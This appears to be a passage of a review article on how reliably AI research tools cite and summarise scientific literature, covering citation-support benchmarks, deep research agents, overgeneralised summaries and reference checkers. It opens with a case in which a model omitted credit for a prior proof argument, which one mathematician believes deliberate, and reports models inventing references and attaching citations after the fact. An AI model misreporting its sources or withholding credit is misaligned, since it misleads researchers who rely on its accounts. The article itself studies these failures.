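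The instructions may partly explain this. Jenne and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra Pro not to discuss whether the literature already settled the conjecture, and they suspect that a model may not distinguish such discussion from giving credit. In the first round, they had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to cite every outside result it used, and its answers cited a median of two sources besides the paper that posed the conjecture. This shows that models will cite sources when asked, though they may still omit some they should cite.

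The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right for the sphere-packing proof. Miller believes the omission was deliberate, but Scientific American doesn't report whether Astra or anyone at OpenAI had read his paper. Records of the model's searches and reading could show whether it had opened the paper. If it hadn't, it would still be hard to tell whether the model learned the argument in training or rediscovered it independently. Either way, Miller and his collaborator published the argument first, and a paper that uses it should cite them.

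## How often do cited papers support what the tool says about them?

In two broad tests, from August 2025 and May 2026, between 24% and 79% of an AI tool's citations supported the statement they were attached to, depending on the tool. A failed citation usually led to a real page on the right subject that didn't support the statement. Few of the failures were invented papers or dead links. Both tests used general research questions, so the figures for theorems or philosophical arguments could differ.

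### Scoring a report claim by claim

To measure citation support, testers split a tool's report into claims and open the source cited for each one. They judge whether the source supports the claim, supports part of it, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

Suppose a tool writes a short report on ratio covers and Pareto sets. The report below is invented, but it cites the two real papers, by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000) and by Zhivotovskiy and his coauthors (2025):

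| Claim | Source cited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of options can match every other option on every goal, up to a factor of 1 + ε | 2000 | Supports |
| The set of options doesn't have to be convex | 2000 | Supports |
| The length of this list depends only on d and ε | 2000 | Contradicts: it also grows with R |
| Every set K has a cover whose size doesn't depend on R | 2025 | Partly supports: K must be convex |
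| A cover can stand in for every mixture of d densities | 2000 | Doesn't address it: this is in the 2025 paper |

Two of the five claims pass, so citation support is 40%. It rises to 60% if the tester also passes partly supported claims, which is one reason scores from different studies are hard to compare. The last claim is true, but the cited paper doesn't contain it. The fourth is more dangerous because it differs from a correct claim by only one condition.

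### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*, using 130 research questions. Each model worked as a deep research agent with web search. A program split their reports into sentences and matched them to their citations. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it.

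For each pair of sentence and source, the team then checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model made the last two judgments. The team calibrated its fact-checking by reviewing 50 to 100 verdicts by hand.

A source that supports a sentence should also be on topic and have a working link. If so, subtracting the pass rates shows where the citations failed. These are the results for the 11 commercial models:

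| Model | Link failed | Off topic | On topic, but claim not supported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 18.9% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.1% | 7.8% | 22.2% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 33.5% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8% | 9.4% | 31.1% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.8% | 13.3% | 29.7% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 3.1% | 5.0% | 37.8% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.1% | 10.6% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
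| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | 13.4% | 32.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 6.3% | 46.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 11.8% | 37.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.7% | 11.9% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks. Someone who checked only that its links opened and the pages looked relevant would accept 94% of its citations, and nearly half of those would be wrong. The three open-source models did worse overall. They produced a cited report for at most 40% of the questions, and their sources supported 24% to 51% of the claims.

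A citation failed the fact check if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain. The published scores don't separate these cases, so they don't mean that half of what GPT-5.4 wrote was false. The program may also have applied some citations to sentences they weren't meant to cover.

The judge may also have seen too little of each source. For the topic check, it received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, less than a thousand words. If the fact check used the same shortened text, it would have failed any claim whose support came later, as it often does in a research paper. The true support rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than the table suggests.

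The sample may also be smaller than it seems, because the models' success rates in producing a cited report include 83.3% and 96.7%, which are possible with 30 questions per model but not with 130.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. With at most two tool calls, such as web searches, the sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With up to 150 calls, support fell to 17% for GPT-5.4 and 58% for Opus 4.6. At least 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

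Onweller and colleagues think the models began to confuse facts from different sources because they had too much material to track. That fits the results, but a report based on two searches may also make fewer and simpler claims, which are easier to support. Some samples also seem small, since Opus 4.6's percentages at ten calls could come from as few as 39 citations. Still, the decline is large and fairly steady in both models. This is a problem for anyone checking novelty, who needs both a wide search to find the right paper and an accurate account of what it contains.

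### An audit of public products

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine finished products through their websites, as an ordinary user would see them, with 303 questions. Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine supplied 135 of the questions. The other 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. The published results are as of 27 August 2025.

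GPT-5 judged each statement against every source the tool had listed, as well as those cited for it. This took about 80,000 judgments and made it possible to calculate two scores:

citation accuracy = (citations whose source supports the statement) / (all citations)

citation thoroughness = (citations whose source supports the statement) / (all pairs of a statement and a listed source that supports it)

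In the team's example, an answer has seven statements, five sources and seven citations. Four of the citations are right, so accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. There are ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, and the answer cites four of them, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% |
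| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 17.9% |

In the text of the study, Gemini's accuracy is 40.3%. Three ordinary AI search engines, from Perplexity, You.com and Microsoft, had accuracies between 40% and 68%.

Low thoroughness means a tool often had a supporting source on its list but didn't cite it. So if a cited source doesn't support a claim, it's worth checking the tool's other sources before deciding that the claim is wrong.

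GPT-5's citations were much more accurate in deep research mode than in ordinary web search. This doesn't necessarily contradict Onweller and colleagues' finding that more searching reduces support, because they changed only the number of tool calls, whereas a company's deep research mode may also use different instructions and training.

The audit left out the roughly 15% of links that its software couldn't open, so its accuracy figures cover only readable pages. GPT-5's verdicts also agreed only moderately with human annotators' on 100 test cases (a correlation of 0.62). That agreement is too weak to make its verdict on any single citation reliable, but GPT-5's errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 79% to 31%.

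The team also measured the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported. It was 12.5% for GPT-5 deep research and 97.5% for Perplexity deep research. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with its other scores, because three or four of the roughly six citations in its average answer were accurate. A figure of 97.5% would mean that almost none of the roughly seven relevant statements in that answer had any support.

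A report can also cite its sources correctly and still mislead by leaving out the other side. GPT-5 deep research argued for or against banning bottled water depending on whether the question asked why it should or shouldn't be banned. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that the tool presented only one side in 55% of the debate questions, the lowest share among the deep research tools they tested. A philosopher who asks why an argument fails could get a list of genuine objections without the published replies.

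### Where the mistakes enter

A deep research agent is often several models working in sequence. One summarises web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and a third assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) checked each step of three open-source systems against only the material that step had received. It covered 20 research questions and checked up to ten sentences per step for each question.

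Steps that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In the MS-Agent system, 0.9% of the sentences in such summaries had a problem, compared with 14.9% in the TrajectoryKit system. Nvidia's AI-Q summarised all the pages from a search together, and its error rate at that step was 62.0%. The systems use different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference.

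The team sorted the mistakes into four types:

- The sentence has no basis in the material the model received.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The sentence is faithful to a cited source, but the model left out the citation.
- The sentence has a citation, but not all the ones it needs.

In AI-Q's final reports, 85% of the mistakes came from the main model, which assembles the report. About 31% of those were sentences with no basis in the material the model had. In the rest, the model had some basis but lost or mishandled the citation. Readers can't tell these two kinds of mistake apart without opening the sources.

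Some of these mistakes seem easy to prevent. Hirsch and colleagues told the main model not to use uncited information and gave it raw excerpts instead of another model's notes. These two changes raised citation support by about five percentage points without making the reports worse.

### OpenScholar

OpenScholar searches a fixed collection instead of the open web. According to Ai2, the collection indexes passages from the full text of 45 million open-access papers. The system retrieves passages relevant to a question, and a model trained for scientific synthesis writes an answer that cites them. The model then generates feedback on the draft to improve its accuracy, coverage and citations.

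The paper on OpenScholar appeared in Nature in February 2026. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) describes its main comparison. Experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine compared the system's answers with ones written by PhD students and postdocs. They preferred the answers from one version of OpenScholar 51% of the time and those from another version 70% of the time. For ChatGPT's answers, the figure was 31%. (The article calls the second version ScholarQABench, but that is the name of the team's benchmark.)

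The experts preferred OpenScholar's answers mainly for their breadth and depth, which doesn't show that the answers were more accurate. The answers were also much longer, averaging 706 and 1,447 words for the two versions, compared with 424 for the human ones. UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar* describes the system's citation accuracy as on par with that of human experts, and gives the number of expert judges as 16. This is a good result, but a system that matches experts can still be wrong, because people also cite papers that don't support their claims.

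In the same study, GPT-4o and Llama models answering from memory, without retrieval, made up 78% to 98% of the paper titles they cited, with the highest rates in biomedicine. Judging by the abstracts, most of the real papers they cited didn't support the claim either, so their citation accuracy was close to zero. The study found no fabricated papers in OpenScholar's answers on computer science or biomedicine.

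Those general models date from 2024, and newer ones invent far fewer references. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, published in July 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT about a set of 70 recommendations in orthopaedics and received 2,736 references. Of these, 7% were fabricated and about half had at least one wrong detail. The researchers checked whether the references were real and correct, but not whether the papers supported ChatGPT's answers.

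### Conclusions that grow in the summary

A model can summarise a text inaccurately even when it has only that text to read. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

The researchers looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader: turning a finding about particular people into a claim about a whole category, changing a result from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for this group,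 leaving out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

The next table covers 100 medical abstracts. It gives the share of summaries with a broad conclusion where the abstract had none, both for a plain request and for one that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
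| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Twenty of the abstracts already had a broad conclusion, so Llama broadened 71 of the 80 that it could have.

Asking for accuracy made most of the models less accurate. Across the study, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they haven't tested this. Reducing the randomness of the output cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but people who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change that setting.

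For 100 medical articles, the researchers also had expert-written summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions weren't significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts' summaries.

This is often misread as "nearly five times as likely". If a share p of summaries has a broad conclusion, the odds are

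p / (1 − p)

Suppose 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion. Their odds would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21 for the AI summaries, which is a share of 1.21/2.21, or about 55%. The AI summaries would then be about 2.7 times as likely to have a broad conclusion.

The measure is also rather strict. It counts "the drug reduces risk" as broader than "the drug reduced risk", though many readers would take them to mean the same thing. Tense doesn't matter in mathematics, because theorems are normally stated in the present tense. The closest mathematical equivalent to broadening a claim this way is leaving out one of a theorem's hypotheses, and the study doesn't show how often that happens.

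### Do newer models still overgeneralise?

No one seems to have directly replicated Peters and Chin-Yee's study with models released after March 2025. A replication would be useful because the newer models they tested mostly did worse than the older ones. The indirect evidence from later models is mixed and all comes from medicine.

GPT-5 still tends to overstate evidence, according to *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*. When asked whether fixing the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy use their arms, it acknowledged that there were no randomised trials but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". It also sometimes confused a lack of evidence with evidence that a treatment doesn't work.

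Results were better in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. Neither model invented or distorted anything in 75 answers, but about nine in ten answers omitted something the experts had included. Two smaller models sometimes invented or distorted something, Gemini 2.5 Flash in two answers and GPT-5 Nano in seven.

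*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 in November 2025. Each model received the PDFs of a medical consensus statement on knee injuries and summarised them in up to 300 words. The test found no significant differences, but this doesn't prove that the summaries were equally good, and the test covered only one consensus statement.

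The models in these two studies had the full papers. A search tool that can reach only the abstract may do worse, even if its model is just as good. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had one model judge how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, the model judged the result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section, where authors often add their doubts. The study used only one publisher's journals.

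### Facts the paper doesn't state plainly

Extracting a specific fact is simpler than summarising, so studying extraction helps show what makes a paper hard to report. In *Data extraction by generative artificial intelligence*, Jansen, Liebenow and colleagues (2025) had eight models extract 186 kinds of information from 2,179 psychology studies. They compared more than 300,000 answers from the models with the answers people had recorded for 22 published reviews.

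The models' accuracy was excellent for 12% of the variables and unacceptable on every measure for 20%. For another 46%, it was acceptable on some measures but not on others. Accuracy depended most on the variable and least on the choice of model. The models did better on the context of a study than on the numbers needed to calculate effect sizes.

IPN, the research team's institute, says accuracy was higher when the information needed was clear and the paper stated it unambiguously. Jansen and colleagues also found better results in reviews that described their variables in more detail. A researcher can apply this by asking a specific question, such as "does Theorem 3 require K to be convex?", instead of "what does this paper prove?".

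Theorems often depend on conditions stated elsewhere in the paper, such as a remark in the introduction that all rings are commutative. The psychology results suggest that a model would often miss such conditions, though the study didn't test mathematics.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) reports that AI models needed less than an hour in total for work that would have taken one person more than 6,500 hours. But they were consistently less accurate than the human coders, assuming that the coders were right. Macnamara also warns that someone who gives a model only the PDF may believe it has covered everything, when a careful person would also read the supplementary material and other versions of the paper.

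A model can find the right passage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Macnamara cites a 2024 study by Lai and colleagues in which ChatGPT and Claude assessed clinical trials for possible bias. In 57% of their errors, the models identified the correct grounds for a judgment but then judged wrongly. In the other 43%, they missed or misidentified the evidence.

Omissions are common in AI summaries of papers. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) found that models extracted mostly correct information but consistently left out key details. Task-specific prompts increased the share of information they found by up to 15%. Checking whether citations support a report's claims can't detect omissions, because it only covers the claims that are in the report. *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) argues that tools should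 tell readers how much a summary leaves out and how easily they could recover it.

### Four errors that matter in technical work

A mathematician, physicist or philosopher has particular reason to worry about four kinds of error. The studies here measure some of them better than others:

| Error | Example | Has it been measured? |
|---|---|---|
| A dropped hypothesis | "Every set has a small ratio cover", when the theorem requires a convex set | Only a close relative: Peters and Chin-Yee counted broadened conclusions in science and medicine |
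| A wrong theorem number | The tool cites Theorem 2.6 for a result that is Theorem 2.7 | In search, not in summaries: TheoremSearch sometimes found the right paper but not the right theorem |
| A conjecture reported as proved | "Erdős showed" something that he only asked | Only a close relative: GPT-5 overstated the evidence in medical questions |
| An opponent's view attributed to the author | "Gettier argues that knowledge is justified true belief" | Not counted separately in any of the studies above |

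A checker who only looks for a matching sentence in the cited paper could miss several kinds of error. If a tool says that Gettier's "Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?" defends the view that knowledge is justified true belief, the checker will find that view in the paper, because Gettier had to describe it before attacking it. If the tool reports a conjecture as a theorem, the wording may match exactly except for "we conjecture" in place of "we prove". The tool may also give the wrong theorem number for a claim the paper does support. To catch these errors, the checker has to read enough of the paper to know how it uses the sentence.

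Omitting one of a theorem's hypotheses does far more harm than giving the wrong theorem number, but citation-support scores count either error as one failed citation, if the judge notices it.

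## Does finding the right paper make the summary right?

Finding the right paper does not make the summary right. Tools that search equally well can differ greatly in how accurately they report what they find. In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked six AI systems to write reports on the topics of 100 published survey papers. OpenAI's Deep Research, which runs on the company's o3 model, found 3.3% of the works on the surveys' reference lists, and o3 with a simple search tool found 3.1%. But the sources supported 79% of Deep Research's cited statements and only 31% of o3's.

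Both recall figures look worse than they are because Deep Research cited only about ten works per report, while the reference lists averaged 153. Even if every work it cited had been on the list, recall would have been only about 6%.

### Why one test has to measure both

Citation-support scores depend heavily on who does the checking, so combining a tool's search score from one test with its support score from another can mislead. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five automatic checkers on the same AI-written answers. The checkers marked between about 3% and 18% of the citations as unsupported. On 208 examples labelled by people, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the properly supported claims and the strictest accepted 25%, so much of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations.

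The same product can also score very differently in two tests. Deep Research scored 79% in *ReportBench* but at most 50% for citation precision in *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which came out in the same month.

Recall and support rate measure different things, even within one test, so subtracting a recall of 40% from a support rate of 60% is meaningless. It is useful instead to see how each score changes from one tool to another, or when the testers change what the tool can read.

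### A test against a 102-article review

Al Kalbani and colleagues published the most complete test of this kind in November 2026. It covers the literature on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern in which warm, dry air flows over moist air and which is linked to severe storms in western Europe. A 2025 review led by a member of the team had found 102 articles that use the term. Only 18 discuss the plume in any depth, and the other 84 mention it in passing.

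In July and August 2026, five tools searched for articles containing the exact phrase "Spanish plume". OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 42 of the 102 articles, ChatGPT Deep Research found 40, Gemini Deep Research 16, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 15 and Claude's web interface 7. Together they found 57. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so it may have found more.

The team then gave PDFs of all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google assistant that answers from uploaded documents. Each tool entered details of every article into a database and wrote a synthesis of the literature on ten themes. Two experts rated the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written which. One had led the 2025 review, and the other was a storm researcher who had not worked on it.

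| | Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles found without a library login | 42 of 102 | 15 of 102 | not scored |
| Articles found with a library login | 82 of 102 | 79 of 102 | not tested |
| In-depth articles recognised | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Passing mentions mistaken for in-depth articles | 66 of 84 | 34 of 84 | 65 of 84 |
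| Quotations that were word for word | 100 of 100 | 101 of 101 | 94 of 101 |
| Accuracy of synthesis (first expert, second expert) | 3.7, 3.8 | 4.3, 3.6 | 4.2, 3.7 |
| Insight of synthesis (first expert, second expert) | 3.2, 2.4 | 4.2, 2.5 | 3.4, 2.3 |

Access made a large difference to the search. The library login gave the tools subscriptions and let them into some websites that had blocked them, and the test can't separate the two effects. The American Meteorological Society's website had blocked Claude Code even from free articles. The index mattered too. Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183.

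In the next step, Codex and Claude Code had every article available, so search problems can't explain their mistakes. They quoted the articles perfectly but often treated a passing mention as a discussion of the topic. Without a login, Codex had found nearly three times as many articles as Claude Code, but it was much worse at telling mentions from discussions. The equivalent mistake in a novelty check would be to treat a paper that mentions a theorem in its introduction as one that proves it.

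Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *MetaSyn*, a medical benchmark that scores AI systems separately on finding, selecting and synthesising studies for published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Systems whose first search found more of the right studies didn't necessarily select better ones.

The experts found the plume syntheses mostly accurate but not very insightful. The second expert called the output "just a summary without any insights". All three tools overstated how far the literature agrees, and one claimed "absolute consensus", although the instructions allowed this only if the sources showed it. None identified Spain as lying on the air's path from Africa, which is central to the debate about where the plume comes from.

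The experts also found errors that a citation check would miss. One synthesis described the plume as warm, moist air. The tool could accurately cite several of the articles for this, but the description contradicts the original 1968 definition of the plume as dry air. NotebookLM also attributed a sentence to an article when it came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

Al Kalbani and colleagues therefore concluded that the tools did not synthesise the literature effectively. The factual errors and the false consensus are stronger evidence for this than the low ratings for insight. The instructions penalised unsupported statements and did not include a request for interpretation, which could have made the tools' output more cautious. The two experts also gave the same rating only 24% of the time, and the first expert's ratings were almost a point higher on average. Each tool did each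 task once, on one topic.

The team makes eight recommendations. Researchers should search with library access and check where the tool was blocked, search publishers' websites and databases directly, and look separately for older work. They should write detailed instructions, judge each article's importance themselves, and check claims and quotations against the sources. They should also ignore how confident the tool sounds and have an expert review the result.

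### Simple tasks on public websites

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PaperAsk*, tested much simpler tasks. They typed questions into the public websites for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and people checked every answer. The ranges show the best and worst results among the models:

| Task | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Give the reference details of 3 papers from their exact titles | 2–9% |
| Do the same for 10 papers | 48–98% |
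| Find all the papers on a topic from a given month | 68–80% |
| Extract five details from one paper, given its link | 73–91% |
| Judge 3 claims about papers, given their links | 12–18% |
| Do the same for 10 claims | 54–72% |

One mistake anywhere in an answer counted as a failure, which makes the longer tasks look worse than they are. If a model judges each claim correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right with probability

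q¹⁰

Gemini got all ten claims right 46% of the time, which corresponds to q = 92.5% per claim. Its result for three claims corresponds to about 95%, so its accuracy barely fell. By the same calculation, GPT-4o's accuracy on reference details fell much more, from about 99% per paper when it was asked for three papers to 68% when it was asked for ten.

The topic searches found at most 38% of the right papers, but when given a link, the same models usually judged a single claim correctly. However, they were bad at finding specific details, such as the last sentence of a paper's introduction or the caption of a table. They often returned part of the abstract instead of the introduction, and some of the captions came from other web pages about the paper.

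### Reading only part of the paper

A likely cause of these reading errors is that the models saw too little of the paper. When Wu and colleagues supplied the full text through a programming interface, the failure rate for three claims fell from 12–18% to 1–3%. On the websites, the models seemed to start with the abstract and stop reading once they had enough to answer.

The websites also retrieved many more sources than the researchers had linked to. Wu and colleagues think the extra text confused the models. When asked for the details of ten papers, GPT-5 often returned fewer than ten, while Gemini made up what was missing. In 35% of its answers, Gemini invented arXiv identifiers that led to other papers.

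Many search tools use only titles and abstracts. According to *PARNESS* (2026), the rest of a paper is 30 to 50 times longer than its abstract. Most hypotheses and exceptions can't fit in the abstract.

Full text doesn't always produce a better summary, though. *Affinage* (2026) describes a system that summarises what is known about individual genes. Reading full papers gave it 16% more findings, but an AI judge preferred the full-text summaries in 20 cases and the abstract-only ones in 24, with 33 ties. The system could obtain the full text of only about 46% of the papers, which may have limited the benefit. A missing detail also tends to matter less in a general overview of a gene than in a theorem, where leaving out a hypothesis can make the statement false.

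### Losing details between steps

A deep research agent may condense a paper several times before it writes the final report. Hirsch and colleagues checked each step separately and also traced unsupported sentences in the report back through the steps to the model that introduced the mistake.

In one case, Nvidia's AI-Q system was collecting information about the US Space Force. The search tool's summary included a commitment to share tracking data that wasn't in any of the pages it summarised. A second model copied the commitment into its notes with the links that came with the summary, and the main model then repeated it in the report. These two models had accurately repeated what they were given, and the links led to real articles, but none of the articles mentioned the commitment.

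Condensing can also make an error harder to notice. In another case, a model invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud, including commands, and cited Google's real documentation. The main model turned this into a vague statement about setting limits on a schedule. A reader could have disproved the commands by looking them up, but the vague statement is harder to check. Similarly, if the first summary of the ratio-cover theorem leaves out the convexity hypothesis, every later step can be faithful to its input and the report will still be wrong.

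The sources supported 59% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports, 29% in MS-Agent's and 7% in TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent sometimes cited the code number of an internal note, which means nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit ran one small model at every step, and 95% of its errors were statements with no basis in the material it had.

Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model's ability at each step matters more than the number of steps. In the other two systems, the weaker models early in the process invented more than the stronger model that assembled the report. The team didn't test this by swapping the models. Its automatic verdicts matched human verdicts on only 76% of 50 sentences, so the individual cases are more convincing than the exact percentages.

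### Memory and citations added afterwards

A model may also answer from memory rather than from the text it has just retrieved. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5 how many tables there are in the conference version of "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper behind modern language models. It answered four and gave a caption for the fourth, but that version has only three, and the caption belongs to the arXiv version. The researchers found that models also kept to a fixed answer about other well-known papers, even when the retrieved text contradicted it. If a theorem's number changed between a preprint and the journal version, a model could cite the wrong number in the same way.

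Sometimes the model writes a sentence from memory and then looks for a source to attach to it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation and illustrates it with a question about the capital of Germany. A model that has already learned that the answer is Berlin may cite a document because it supports that answer, or merely because it contains the word "Berlin". In the first case the citation is correct, but the answer doesn't depend on it, so the model might have written the same sentence whatever the document contained.

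*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tests for such citations. The researchers took passages that a model had not cited and added four words to link them to a claim. Across four datasets, 2.9% to 14.8% of the cited sentences (10.7% on average) then pointed to a passage whose only connection with the claim was those four words. Three search agents built on the same model had similar rates, so their extra training had not eliminated the problem.

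### Accurate summaries of the wrong papers

The gap can also run the other way. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, gave a small model that runs on a laptop 63 research questions from recent papers on machine learning and language technology. The works that each paper cited counted as the right sources. In some runs, the model received those works, and in others, it received whatever a search had found. Chaganti also varied how much of each source the model could read:

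| Sources supplied | Characters per source | Claims supported by the cited source | Right sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right sources | 400 | 37% | 63% |
| Right sources | 1,500 | 58% | 60% |
| Search results | 400 | 45% | 40% |
| Search results | 1,500 | 58% | 40% |

Showing the model 1,500 characters per source made its reports of search results as accurate as its reports of the right sources. But the extra text didn't help it cite more of the right sources. The search had found only 43% of them, and the model cited more than nine-tenths of those, so most of the sources it missed were ones the search hadn't found.

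More text also helped when measured with a second automatic checker, but that checker gave 65% for the right sources and 61% for the search results, so the two may not be exactly equal. The study also provides little evidence about reading whole papers, because even 1,500 characters is only about 250 words, roughly the length of an abstract.

In a separate set of shorter reports, Chaganti had the system go back and remove unsupported claims, rewrite them or change their citations. This raised the share of supported claims from 44% to 66–69%, but lowered the share of right sources cited from 39% to 27–30%.

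For a novelty check, accurate summaries of the wrong papers can be more misleading than obvious errors. Suppose a tool had searched for the ratio-cover theorem and summarised ten papers on density estimation perfectly, but missed the 2000 paper on Pareto sets. A researcher could check every citation, find no mistakes and still wrongly conclude that the idea was new.

### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

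Models have become better at reading papers, at least when they can open them properly. Wu and colleagues repeated the task of extracting five details, this time using a programming interface that let the models search and open pages in several steps. GPT-5 got all five right for 88–92% of the papers, compared with 39–51% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 had managed only 27% on the public website, so how a company runs a model can matter as much as which model it runs. The more careful runs took three to five times as long.

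The evidence for better searching is weaker. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked seven deep research agents to find the papers cited in 72 expert surveys about language models. The best, o3, found 21%. When the team repeated the test with three more recent agents and a different prompt, none found more than 25%. The newer agents did better mainly because they listed more papers, including more irrelevant ones.

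*TaxoBench* also gave newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, the same papers the experts had used and asked them to arrange the papers in a hierarchy of categories. At their lowest reasoning settings, the models produced hierarchies about three to three and a half levels deep, compared with nearly five for the experts. Higher settings didn't close the gap. This shows that models with the right papers still organise a field differently from experts, but the test doesn't measure whether they report each paper accurately.

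The plume test used some of the newest models in these studies. With a library login, Codex and Claude Code found about 80% of the articles and quoted them perfectly. Copying text is therefore no longer the main difficulty for such models, but they still struggled to judge what an article contributes. Nobody seems to have measured both abilities on the leading models of late 2026.

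## Which checks catch the errors?

Most checks catch only one kind of error. A database lookup can show that Pommerenke published an article on polynomials in 1961, but not what he proved in it.

| Error | Cheapest check that catches it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The paper doesn't exist | Search for the title in two or three databases | A real paper with the wrong authors or year |
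| A detail is wrong | Compare the title, authors, journal and year with the publisher's page | A correct reference to a paper that doesn't support the claim |
| The paper doesn't support the claim | Read the cited passage | A condition stated elsewhere in the paper |
| The result isn't really a match | Read the definitions and hypotheses | A better match in another paper |
| The search missed a paper | Search again in different words and in a different index | Anything that is in neither index |

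PhilLit's comparison with database records, for instance, covers only existence and details.

### Checking references automatically

When Sakai and colleagues checked references by hand, they followed the DOI or link if there was one and otherwise searched for the title. They called a reference hallucinated only if they found no such paper, or if at least two main details, such as the title and authors, were wrong.

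Programs can check a whole reference list, but they raise many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* reports a trial of five programs on 104 references, 33 of them bad. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 bad ones. HalRef flagged 73% of the bad references and 75% of the good ones, so its warnings didn't help separate the two on this set.

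How much false alarms matter depends on how many references are bad to begin with. If a share b of them are bad, and a checker flags a share d of the bad ones and a share f of the good ones, then

share of flags that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured d and f for language models on 1,119 references to computer science papers. They consider 2% a realistic value of b for conference papers. The last column uses 30%, an invented figure for the raw output of a careless tool:

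| Model | Bad references flagged | Good references flagged | Flags that are right if 2% are bad | If 30% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 6% | 59% |
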